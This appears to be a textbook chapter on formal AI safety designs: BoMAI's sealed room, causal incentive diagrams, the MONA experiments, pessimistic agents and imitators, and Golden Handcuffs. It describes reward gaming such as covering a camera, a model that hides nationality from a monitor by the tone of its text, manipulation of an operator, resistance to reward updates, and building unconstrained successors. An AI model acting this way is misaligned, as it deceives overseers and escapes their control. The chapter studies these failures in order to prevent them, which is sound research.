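A machine could maximise its score without restraint and still be harmless if nothing outside its task affected the score. Cohen and colleagues tried to define such a machine with Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), the agent whose competence theorem appeared earlier. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. It is myopic because it plans only for the current episode's rewards, and boxed because it runs in a sealed room.

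### The room

A human operator sits in the room with the computer. At each step BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator might ask for a research proposal and reward it according to how promising it looks. To leave, the operator presses a button. Before the door opens, the computer ends the episode and records a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Episodes also have a time limit, and a new one begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

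*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives a design for the room. The operator works inside a glass box surrounded, from the inside out, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can read the screen but cannot take the machine apart.

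BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can act there only after leaving the room. By then, the episode's rewards are final. Taking over the world would therefore earn BoMAI nothing in the current episode, and it doesn't count rewards from later ones.

### When the mentor takes over

To avoid the dangers of exploring alone, BoMAI hands some episodes over to the mentor, who is a different person from the operator. The mentor takes over an episode with probability

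$$p=\min\{1,\ \eta\,G\}$$

where G is how much BoMAI expects to learn from the episode about the world and the mentor, and η is a constant that the designers choose.

The mentor's help becomes rare over time. In each episode BoMAI expects to learn at least p times G, which is at least p²/η. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so these amounts cannot add up to infinity. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of p² over all episodes is at most

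$$\frac{\eta\,H}{w(\mu)\,w(\pi^h)}$$

where H is the entropy of BoMAI's initial beliefs, a measure of its uncertainty, and $w(\mu)$ and $w(\pi^h)$ are the probabilities it initially gives to the true environment and the mentor's true policy. If the bound is 50, then on average at most 5,000 episodes have a p of 0.1 or more. But the bound can be enormous, because BoMAI may start by giving the truth a tiny probability.

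The competence theorem follows from this. Once p is close to zero, BoMAI expects to learn little more from the mentor, so it must already predict the results of the mentor's actions well. It also learns to predict the results of its own actions, because it sees them. It chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, so if both sets of predictions are accurate, its plan cannot be much worse than the mentor's. This relies on Assumption 1, that BoMAI's hypotheses include the truth.

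### Getting the agent to believe in the box

Outside events cannot change the rewards, but BoMAI also has to believe this. The ambiguity between the magic box and the camera applies here too, because BoMAI's reward might be either the number the operator types or whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell of the computer. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into doing something outside the room that later changes the cell.

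Cohen and colleagues deal with this by restricting the memory of BoMAI's world models, which are programs that read actions and output observations and rewards. During an episode, a world model can use only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but cannot output anything. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode can simulate the room in the small memory and update everything else afterwards. If a model's rewards depend on what the operator will do after leaving, it must compute this before outputting them, so it must simulate part of the outside world in the small memory too.

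The initial probability of a model is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, a model that needs ten more memory cells starts out 10²⁰ times less probable, other things being equal. The 2021 version also penalises a program's internal states, since doubling their number is equivalent to adding a memory cell. The penalty matters because BoMAI plans only with its most probable model.

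Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards match some real quantity that does not depend on the outside effects of BoMAI's actions in the same episode. An agent that plans with a benign model is unambitious, because in its model nothing it could achieve outside would raise its score. Assumption 2 states that any model that is not benign, but predicts accurately enough what happens under BoMAI's actual policy, needs more memory than the true model. The safety theorem is then

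$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ P\left[\text{from some episode onwards, BoMAI plans only with benign models}\right]=1$$

The proof starts from an earlier result of Hutter's, that a learner of this kind eventually uses only models that predict accurately under its own policy. If β is small enough, the true model starts with more than a thousand times the combined probability of all the models that need more memory. The chance that those models keep overtaking it forever is then less than one in a thousand. If they eventually stop, then from some episode onwards BoMAI's chosen model is accurate and needs no more memory than the true one. By Assumption 2, such a model must be benign.

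Most of the difficulty is therefore in Assumption 2. The 2021 paper offers some evidence from ten standard reinforcement learning tasks with 2 to 24 state variables. For each task, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network among agents that scored above the median. These networks ranged in width from 8 to 1,600 units and tended to be wider for tasks with more variables. This is weak support, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. For example, two tasks with 24 variables needed widths of 400 and 1,600. As Cohen and colleagues say, a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

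### What "asymptotically" leaves open

The theorem doesn't limit how long BoMAI takes to become unambitious. Until then, it may plan with a model in which outside events affect its reward, and a single such plan could be catastrophic. For any fixed β, there may also be some chance that it never becomes unambitious. A smaller β reduces this chance but makes the true model less probable at the start. If β is 0.01 and simulating the room takes a million cells, the true model's starting probability is roughly 10^(−2,000,000) at best. The bound on the mentor's help grows as this probability shrinks.

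Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to be unambitious long before the theorem guarantees it. It should learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, and the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. To make elaborate plans for the outside world, it would need detailed knowledge of a place it never observes directly, which should take much longer to acquire. The argument is plausible, but they present it as informal. It also doesn't rule out the memory-cell hypothesis, which is about changing rewards that the computer has already recorded.

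In 2019 Cohen posted a draft on LessWrong, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and paid prizes for the best comments. One commenter thought that the theorem needed no special treatment of memory, because a wrong model loses probability whenever its predictions fail and so can mislead the agent only a finite number of times. An eventual guarantee would then hold even for an agent that had tried several dangerous plans and survived. Cohen replied that he wanted harmful models to lose without anyone testing them. He also suggested letting the mentor control all the early episodes, but admitted that this would not cover the whole dangerous period, because BoMAI's own predictions would also take longer to become accurate.

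The draft penalised computing time instead of memory. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out that a model could avoid almost all of the penalty by storing precomputed answers, so the penalty would have no effect until after an extremely large number of episodes. Cohen accepted the criticism and later replaced the prior. Wei Dai won the largest prize for raising a related concern about accurate world models that contain agents trying to mislead the learner.

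Another objection, which also applies to the published version, is that operators deciding what reward to give may think about what will happen after they leave the room. A model that simulates those later events might predict the operator better, in which case simulating the outside world would take little or no extra memory. Cohen answered that people imagine only a small part of what will happen, so most of the simulation would still be wasted. That seems likely, but Assumption 2 requires this to be true of every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign.

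### Is the room enough?

Some commenters objected that a superintelligent machine might know physics that its builders don't and find a way to send signals through the walls. Cohen thought this very unlikely, given how little energy a person and a computer in a sealed room have available. He agreed that the whole argument depends on the room, since BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world only if the room is secure.

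The operator is inside the room, so they have no such protection. Several people noted that BoMAI would manipulate the operator whenever this earned more reward than an honest answer. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. BoMAI has an incentive to answer no, because an operator who leaves for hospital opens the door and ends the rewards. Letting the operator give a single reward that ends the episode would remove this incentive. Christiano objected more generally that the operator gets answers that look good but may not be good.

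Cohen accepts that BoMAI will be convincing before it is correct, but thinks people can safely fix this by trial and error. If a proposal fails outside the room, the operators return knowing more and ask for the best argument against the next one. A second person could also watch the operator for signs of manipulation and end the episode. Wei Dai doubted that such failures are always survivable. An operator might leave with a persuasive but harmful idea and spread it, even though BoMAI had no incentive to affect anything outside. Cohen answered that accidents are much less likely than plans to be catastrophic. This is a good reason to prefer BoMAI to a machine with wider goals, but it doesn't show that repeated attempts are safe.

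The room also limits what BoMAI can do. For a robot to clean a floor under these rules, it would have to be sealed in the room with the floor, the camera and the owner, and it could still cover the camera.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

The argument about the room is an example of a more general method. A causal influence diagram shows an agent's decision, its utility and the other relevant variables, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to find out what an agent might want to control. For the cleaning robot, two chains of arrows lead to the reward:

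$$\text{action}\to\text{floor}\to\text{picture}\to\text{reward}$$

$$\text{action}\to\text{camera's view}\to\text{picture}\to\text{reward}$$

They define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X as follows. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if X responded as though the agent had chosen d, while everything else responded to what it really chose. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

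$$\mathbf{E}[U_{X_d}]\neq\mathbf{E}[U]$$

The robot's best plan in the earlier example was to cover the camera with a photograph and stop anyone from moving it, which had a value of 0.95. If the photograph had not changed the camera's view, the same plan would have had a value of 0, because the floor was dirty. The plan's value depends on controlling the camera's view, so the robot has an incentive to control it.

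Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive to control X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. The robot would benefit from less mud on the owners' shoes, because the mud affects the floor. But if no arrow leads from the robot's actions to the shoes, the robot has no such incentive to control them. In BoMAI's diagram, no chain runs from its actions through the outside world to the rewards of the same episode.

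The method requires no numbers, but it cannot show how strong an incentive is, and someone has to know which arrows belong in the diagram. The diagram represents the designers' model of the world, whereas the agent acts on its own model, so Cohen and colleagues also needed a theorem about beliefs. The absence of an incentive also doesn't prevent accidents, since a robot with no incentive to interfere with the camera might still knock it over.

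### Removing an arrow

Designers can use a diagram to decide which chain to break. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It may learn to make users more emotional, because emotional users click more predictably. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward.

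Current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and Hutter analyse in their work on reward tampering, applies the same idea to the program that calculates the reward. Let $R_t$ be the reward function in use at step t and $s_t$ the input it receives. An ordinary agent at step k maximises the first of these sums, and the modified agent maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma^{t-k}R_t(s_t)\qquad\qquad\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma^{t-k}R_k(s_t)$$

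The modified agent evaluates every possible future with its current reward function. If the cleaning robot considers replacing its reward program with one that always returns 1, it scores the resulting dirty floor with its current program, so the replacement offers no benefit.

This can also give the robot a reason to prevent updates. Suppose the owners want to update the program so that the robot also cleans the bathroom. If the robot predicts that the update will make it spend less time on the hall floor, the update looks bad by its present objective. A variant avoids this by planning as if it would keep pursuing its present objective whatever happened to the program. It then has no reason to cause or prevent an update, but it also has no reason to keep the update mechanism working.

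Neither version protects the camera, because covering the lens changes only the program's input. The present program still gives the full reward for a picture of a clean floor. To remove the incentive to tamper with the camera, the designers would have to base the reward on the state of the floor itself, or on an estimate of it that the robot cannot distort.

A path-specific objective, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed in 2022, counts only effects that reach the reward through approved causal paths. The designers choose a variable that the agent should not try to influence and calculate the reward as if that variable had followed its default course. For the robot, they might calculate what the camera would have shown if the robot had left it alone. Covering the lens then earns no reward while the floor stays dirty, and cleaning earns as much as before.

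The calculation needs a causal model accurate enough to predict what the camera would have shown, and the designers have to think of the camera in advance. The method also makes the robot indifferent to the camera rather than careful with it. If the lens were a convenient place to hang a wet cloth, the robot would have no reason to avoid hanging one there. The method therefore works best for things that are hard to damage by accident but easy to exploit on purpose.

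### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

BoMAI has never run, but researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a related idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise only the reward for its next step. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". An agent with no foresight would be useless for long tasks, so part of each reward is an overseer's judgement of how much the step will help later. In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

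$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The overseer must judge the step without seeing its results.

A causal diagram shows that ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. In the earlier example, covering the camera earned reward only in later steps. A robot trained with MONA would therefore learn to do it only if the overseer approved of carrying a photograph to the lens. The overseer could withhold approval simply because they saw no good reason for the action, without recognising it as cheating.

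Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three tasks. In the first, with ten training runs per method, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. The task is rather artificial, because the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

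In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The data were rigged so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Over five runs each, both methods kept these penalties below 0.002 out of 1, but the ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. When a Welsh applicant's income barely exceeded her expenses, the agent described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it wrote a warning about very little disposable income. Changing the nationality in the applications greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score and left MONA's almost unchanged.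 MONA scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

The third task closely resembles the cleaning robot's. An agent in a small grid world is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so the agent gets more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes if this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box. Its approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, agents needed a somewhat longer planning horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, they performed well without cheating at some horizon.

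The approval must not depend on results. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision after each summary, and that decision's score served as the approval. The agent soon learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. An agent may also mislead the overseer about the step it is taking. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as possible while the overseer can still judge it accurately.

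MONA limits performance because the agent learns only long-term strategies whose value an overseer can foresee. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned this move, because no overseer would have approved it. Such an agent can still outperform people, since recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes did limited damage, and recommend better monitoring first. They developed MONA for later systems that may learn to evade the monitors.

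## Can it hand over control when it meets something new?

A sealed room protects the outside world only while the machine and everyone it talks to stay inside. A machine that works among people needs another safeguard against dangerous plans. Several proposals make the machine cautious about anything that has never happened before and let a trusted person, the mentor, act in its place when it is unsure. The designers then don't have to list the dangers in advance.

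### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that keeps a list of world models and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 0.95. Call this set $M_\beta$. The agent then follows the policy

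$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in M_\beta}V_\nu^\pi$$

which means that it scores each policy by its value in the worst of these worlds and picks the policy with the best score.

Suppose the cleaning robot has one model in which its reward depends on the state of the floor and another in which it depends on the camera's picture.

| Plan | Value if the floor counts | Value if the picture counts | Worst case |
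|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cover the camera and guard it | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

If the robot gives the picture model a probability of 0.96, covering the camera has an expected value of 0.91, so an ordinary Bayesian agent covers it. A pessimistic robot with β = 0.95 does the same, because the picture model's probability alone exceeds 0.95 and the robot ignores the floor model. With β = 0.99, the robot has to include the floor model too, so it cleans. Cohen and Hutter offer a similar argument as informal motivation. The argument fails if the floor model ever becomes too improbable to be included.

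Pessimism also discourages the agent from trying anything new, so the mentor has to show it what is possible. To decide when to ask, the agent picks a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. It hands over if the result exceeds its own best worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the mentor would get 0.9, the agent's best worst-case value is 0.8 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent hands over with 5% probability. It always hands over if its best worst-case value is zero.

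Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's list includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy. They prove that the agent's value then eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. They give no rate for either result.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be any event that a program can recognise, within a set time limit, from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. With probability at least

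$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes E for the first time. Here $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true world μ, and $c_E$ is a positive number that depends on E.

The proof uses a second world, $\mu_E$, which is identical to μ until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. Evidence from before E therefore cannot favour one world over the other, and $\mu_E$ stays $c_E$ times as probable as μ. If β is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ is always among the worlds the agent considers, so the worst-case value of causing E is zero. The agent then prefers any action with a positive worst-case value, or asks the mentor if there is none.

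It is enough that the mentor wouldn't cause the disaster, so the designers never have to define E and the mentor doesn't have to recognise danger. This is less demanding than asking a person to watch the machine and step in, because people may not notice that a strange sequence of actions is leading to disaster.

But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If $w(\mu)$ is one in a billion and $c_E$ is 0.01, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹³. A long initial period under the mentor's control would help by raising the probability the agent assigns to the true world before it takes over.

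The pessimistic agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, choosing heads earns 1, choosing tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that, however pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. For realistic settings, they argue only informally that the agent could do better, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit these.

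### Imitating only what is certain

A more cautious machine would give up rewards and only copy the mentor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the pessimistic imitator described earlier, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human assigns. In that paper, the imitator acts for itself instead of limiting another agent, and it asks for help as before.

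Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the learner could restart after a failure. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. They illustrate their imitator with a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, she decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star. She says yes to a feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With three possible probabilities for each of the 12 combinations of client and feature, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. A client leaves after seeing strong evidence that somebody is choosing differently from her.

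After 1,000 steps, the models that the imitator still considered plausible gave one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The imitator therefore chose that combination with the lowest of these probabilities, 0.11. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left.

The theorem about asking for help is far weaker than this. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of asking at step t, A the number of possible actions, and w the initial probability of the true model of the human. The parameter α sets how improbable a model must be before the imitator ignores it. Then

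$$\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_t\theta_t^3\right]\ \le\ \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

In the restaurant example, α is 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start equally probable, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum cannot exceed the expected number of requests for help, which was about 487. In return, the true model stays on the list with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, so the chance of losing it is at most about five in a billion. As long as it stays on the list, the imitator can never do anything the human would never do.

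The guarantee is much weaker for events that are merely unlikely when the human is in control. Cohen and colleagues prove that such events remain unlikely when the imitator is in control, but with the restaurant numbers their bound is below 1 only for events with a probability smaller than one in 10 to the power of 10¹⁶. Even a perfect imitator would be only as good as the person it copies, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the list of models will often not include an exact model of a real person.

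### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to an agent that maximises reward, but changes the range of rewards instead of searching over worst cases. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes worlds in which they can fall to −L, where L is a large number. An agent that has always received rewards between 0 and 1 has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. The effect is the same if the agent believes that rewards range from 0 to 1 and the designers squeeze the true ones into the top of that range, which for L = 999 would be between 0.999 and 1.

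The agent has one or more trusted mentors and does the following at each step:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a turn, the mentor acts.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the highest value that it expects any policy to achieve. If this is −1 or less, a mentor acts for this step.
3. With probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step t, a mentor chosen at random instead begins a turn of $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, to show the agent what is possible.
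4. If no mentor is acting, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

The mentors' turns become less frequent, but only slowly. With γ = 0.95, they take up about 70% of the time around step 1,000, a third around step one million and 6% around step one billion.

The second rule works as follows. Let p be the agent's credence that the reward will now be −L forever, whatever it does. Otherwise the value is at most 1, so the expected value V satisfies

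$$V\ \le\ 1\cdot(1-p)-L\,p\ =\ 1-(L+1)\,p$$

With L = 999, a credence of 0.002 brings the limit down to 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1, and a mentor takes over. With L = 9, the credence would have to reach 0.2 to bring the limit down to the same value.

### How short a description makes a moment new?

A moment counts as new if a short program can pick it out. The program reads the record of everything that has happened, one symbol at a time, and can stop at any point. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that stops exactly there. The first time somebody covers the camera has a low stopping complexity, because "stop when the lens is first covered" is a short instruction. A moment on an ordinary day has a higher one, because the program may need to contain the number of the step at which to stop.

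The proof uses a closely related quantity, the stopping probability. For a history h it is

$$M_{\text{stop}}(h)=\sum_{q\ \text{stops exactly at}\ h}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the length of program q. This is the probability that a program generated by coin flips stops at that moment. A program can stop only once, so the probabilities along any one history add up to at most 1. No more than 1,000 moments in the agent's whole life can have a stopping probability of 0.001 or more. This is why the agent can be wary of new moments without being wary all the time.

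Ebtekar and Cohen prove that for some constant C, if

$$M_{\text{stop}}(h)\ \ge\ \frac{C}{L+1}$$

then the agent's highest expected value is −1 or less, and a mentor acts. When the agent does act for itself, it never takes an action that would lead to such a moment.

The proof builds worlds with an alarm in them. The agent uses the universal prior, so its beliefs correspond to running a program generated by coin flips. Some of these programs start with a fixed set of instructions, |i| bits long, for combining the two parts that follow, an ordinary world and an alarm program q that reads the history as it unfolds. The combined program behaves exactly like the ordinary world until q stops, after which the reward is −L forever.

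The coin flips produce the instructions with probability $2^{-|i|}$. They produce an alarm that stops exactly at h with probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$. The history before h can't count against these combined worlds, because they predicted it just as well as the ordinary worlds inside them. At h, the agent's credence that the reward will now be −L forever is therefore at least

$$p\ \ge\ 2^{-|i|}\,M_{\text{stop}}(h)$$

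By the earlier inequality, the value is −1 or less whenever p is at least 2/(L+1). This holds if $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$ is at least $2^{|i|+1}/(L+1)$, so C is $2^{|i|+1}$.

The same calculation applies just after an action. If the agent is acting for itself, its best available value is above −1, so the action it picks also has a value above −1. An action leading to a sufficiently new moment has a value of −1 or less, so the agent doesn't pick it.

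### The first time the robot would cover the camera

Suppose the cleaning robot has L = 999 and has cleaned for a year. It gives a credence of 0.002 to worlds in which everything is normal until the camera lens is first covered, after which the reward is always −999. The year of cleaning is no evidence for ordinary worlds over these. Covering the camera is therefore worth at most −1, while cleaning is worth about 0.75, even if the robot gives a credence of 0.00005 to the reward collapsing anyway. The robot therefore cleans, although nobody has told it that the camera matters.

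The robot doesn't need a mentor in this case, since it has a good alternative. But if a child sticks a photograph over the lens, the mentor takes over, because every action now available to the robot comes after the new event. The mentor can remove the photograph or switch the robot off. If the next rewards are normal, they rule out the worlds in which rewards of −999 had already begun, and control soon returns to the robot.

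In the earlier example, a robot with a KL penalty waited for the first snowfall and then covered its camera, because its model of human behaviour was uncertain about what people do after something unprecedented. Golden Handcuffs uses the same uncertainty for safety. When snow first falls, worlds in which snow brings disaster become relevant, and if L is large enough, the robot gives up control.

The protection weakens once an event has happened. After the child's prank, the robot may have learned that a covered lens pays well. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E, and let C now be another constant. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the agent itself causes the n-th occurrence of E, then

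$$n\,\log_2^2(n+1)\ >\ L\cdot2^{-K(E)-C}$$

For n = 1 the left side is 1, so the agent never causes E before a mentor or the environment has done so if

$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C}$$

If L is 1,000 times this minimum, the agent can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences. So a larger L also lets the mentors demonstrate a dangerous event, or clean up after it, several times before the agent might copy it.

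### What one more bit costs

Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L needed to guard against it. An alarm program that is one bit longer takes one more coin flip to generate, so it is half as probable. The agent therefore considers the disaster half as likely, and the disaster must be about twice as bad to have the same effect on the expected value.

This means L = 999 is fine for illustrating the arithmetic but probably too small for safety. Even if the fixed instructions in the proof take only 20 bits, L has to be about two million before the theorem gives any protection, since no stopping probability is larger than 1. If the event takes another 100 bits to describe, L has to be more than 10³⁶. Describing "the lens is covered" in terms of the robot's camera and motors might take fairly few bits, but "the robot has misled its owners" might take thousands, and the deception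 would also have to be recognisable from the robot's own record.

Designers can't simply choose an enormous L, because the guarantee of competence gets worse as L grows. Let $\Delta_t$ be how much higher the best mentor's value is than the agent's at step t, or zero if the agent is at least as good. Count only mentors that the agent picks with a probability of at least ε, and let w be the initial probability of the true world. Write m for 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks (20 if γ = 0.95). Over the first T steps,

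$$\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^2\right]\ \le\ T^{2/3}\left[\frac{m\ln T}{4}+6(L+1)^2+\frac{4(L+2)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1w\right]+4m^2(L+1)^2\left[3\,T^{1/3}+2mL\ln\frac1w\right]$$

Every term grows more slowly than T, so the average squared shortfall goes to zero. This improves on the pessimistic agent of 2020, which had only one mentor and no convergence rate. That agent's safety bound also depended on the probability of the true world, whereas the condition on L doesn't.

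However, the bound rises steeply with L. For large L and T, doubling L multiplies the bound by about four. Because the average falls only with the cube root of T, the agent then needs about 64 times as many steps to reach the same guaranteed average. Ten more bits of protection would take about 10¹⁸ times as many steps. Even with L = 999 and a robot that knew its world from the start, the bound is no better than the trivial limit of one per step until about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, or seven trillion years at one step per second. A real robot might learn much faster than the upper bound suggests, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

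Emergency handovers are easier to limit. Their expected number over the agent's whole life is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1w$$

which is about 1.4 million if L = 999, γ = 0.95 and the true world takes 100 bits to describe.

The competence theorem also compares the agent with the mentors from the agent's current situation, as BoMAI's did. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work by Cohen and Hutter for this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, because an agent that has made a permanent mistake still counts as a success if no policy could do better from there. Golden Handcuffs' safety theorem covers part of this gap, since a disaster that mentors avoid is often a new event.

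Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same place and let them act separately. They prove that the agent's average shortfall and its rate of asking for help both go to zero, even if some mistakes are permanent. Their agent asks for help when its situation is unlike anything it has seen, which requires a measure of similarity between situations and an assumption that what is right in one is nearly right in similar ones. The time needed rises quickly with the number of features, n, that describe a situation. Their bound on the total shortfall, or regret, over T steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so halving the bound on the average takes 16 times as long with one feature and about four million times as long with ten.

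### What Golden Handcuffs leaves unsolved

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent, like AIXI, is incomputable. Cohen and Hutter's time limits would allow a computable version that guards against events a program can recognise quickly, but it would still be extremely slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate the universal prior well enough for engineers to adapt existing methods. They say that experiments will have to show whether any L is both safe and useful.

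The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. If "using a mop" has a short enough description, the robot won't use one until a mentor has. A mentor can demonstrate mopping, but not results that no person can achieve. If the robot could invent a much better way of cleaning, and the result were simple to describe, the theorem would rule it out just as it rules out covering the camera. The agent can still outperform its mentors by combining familiar actions better, as in the example with the coin. More adventurous mentors would help, if someone could prove them safe.

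Safety also requires the mentors to avoid disaster from whatever situation they inherit, which may be harder than avoiding it when they have been in charge all along. For example, a person who takes control of a robot halfway down the stairs with a heavy box may have no safe move. Ebtekar and Cohen leave open how often mentors can meet this requirement.

The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then took over the original could be unable to stop the new machine. The safety theorem seems to give some protection, because "the agent starts a second machine" could be a simple new event. That protection disappears if the mentors regularly do the same kind of thing. For example, an agent that writes software alongside human programmers would see them start new programs every day.

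The agent plans as though no mentor would ever take over. This is similar to some designs for shutdown buttons, but the agent's own estimate of value triggers the handover, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem and pressing a button.

### When some of the probability is missing

The reward range affects AIXI as well as Golden Handcuffs, because AIXI's beliefs already contain a hidden assumption about it. Some programs in the universal prior eventually stop producing observations, for example because they enter an endless loop. Nobody can remove them all, since no program can always tell which others will stop. As a result, the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1.

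In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent that receives no further observations can take no further actions. The missing cases add nothing to the formula for value, so they have the same effect as a state in which the reward is 0 forever.

Whether that is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Suppose the robot earns 0.8 per step for cleaning, and driving off the top of the stairs would destroy it. The robot compares 0.8 with 0 and cleans. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, cleaning earns −0.2 but death still counts as 0, so the robot drives off the edge, even though shifting every reward by the same amount normally doesn't change what an agent does. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain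 death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative.

They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself much further. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and add that a fairly safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

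They also show that an agent can't learn about fatal risks in the usual way. Suppose it gives equal credence to a world with a 10% chance of death at every step and to an otherwise identical safe world. If it survives 44 steps, its credence in the dangerous world falls to about 1%, even if it lives in that world. The only observation that could have corrected it is its own death. AIXI becomes certain that it will survive on the path it is taking, although it may still believe that stepping off a cliff it has never tried would kill it. Golden Handcuffs puts its pessimism in the prior because an agent can't learn from experience to avoid a disaster that happens only once.

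Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability has much to do with death, because they know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop producing output when the agent is about to die. They propose to treat the missing probability as ignorance, so that it might belong to any continuation of the history. Their value function uses the Choquet integral to assign it to the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which gives the same result as the death interpretation.

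The two interpretations can disagree if 0 is not a possible reward. In an example of theirs, action 1 always earns 1, while action 2 earns 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction instead. The reward at step t has a weight of $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the end means death, always choosing action 2 is worth

$$\sum_t 2^{-t}\cdot 2\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac23$$

so action 1 is better. If it means ignorance, the worst possible reward afterwards is 1, and action 2 is worth

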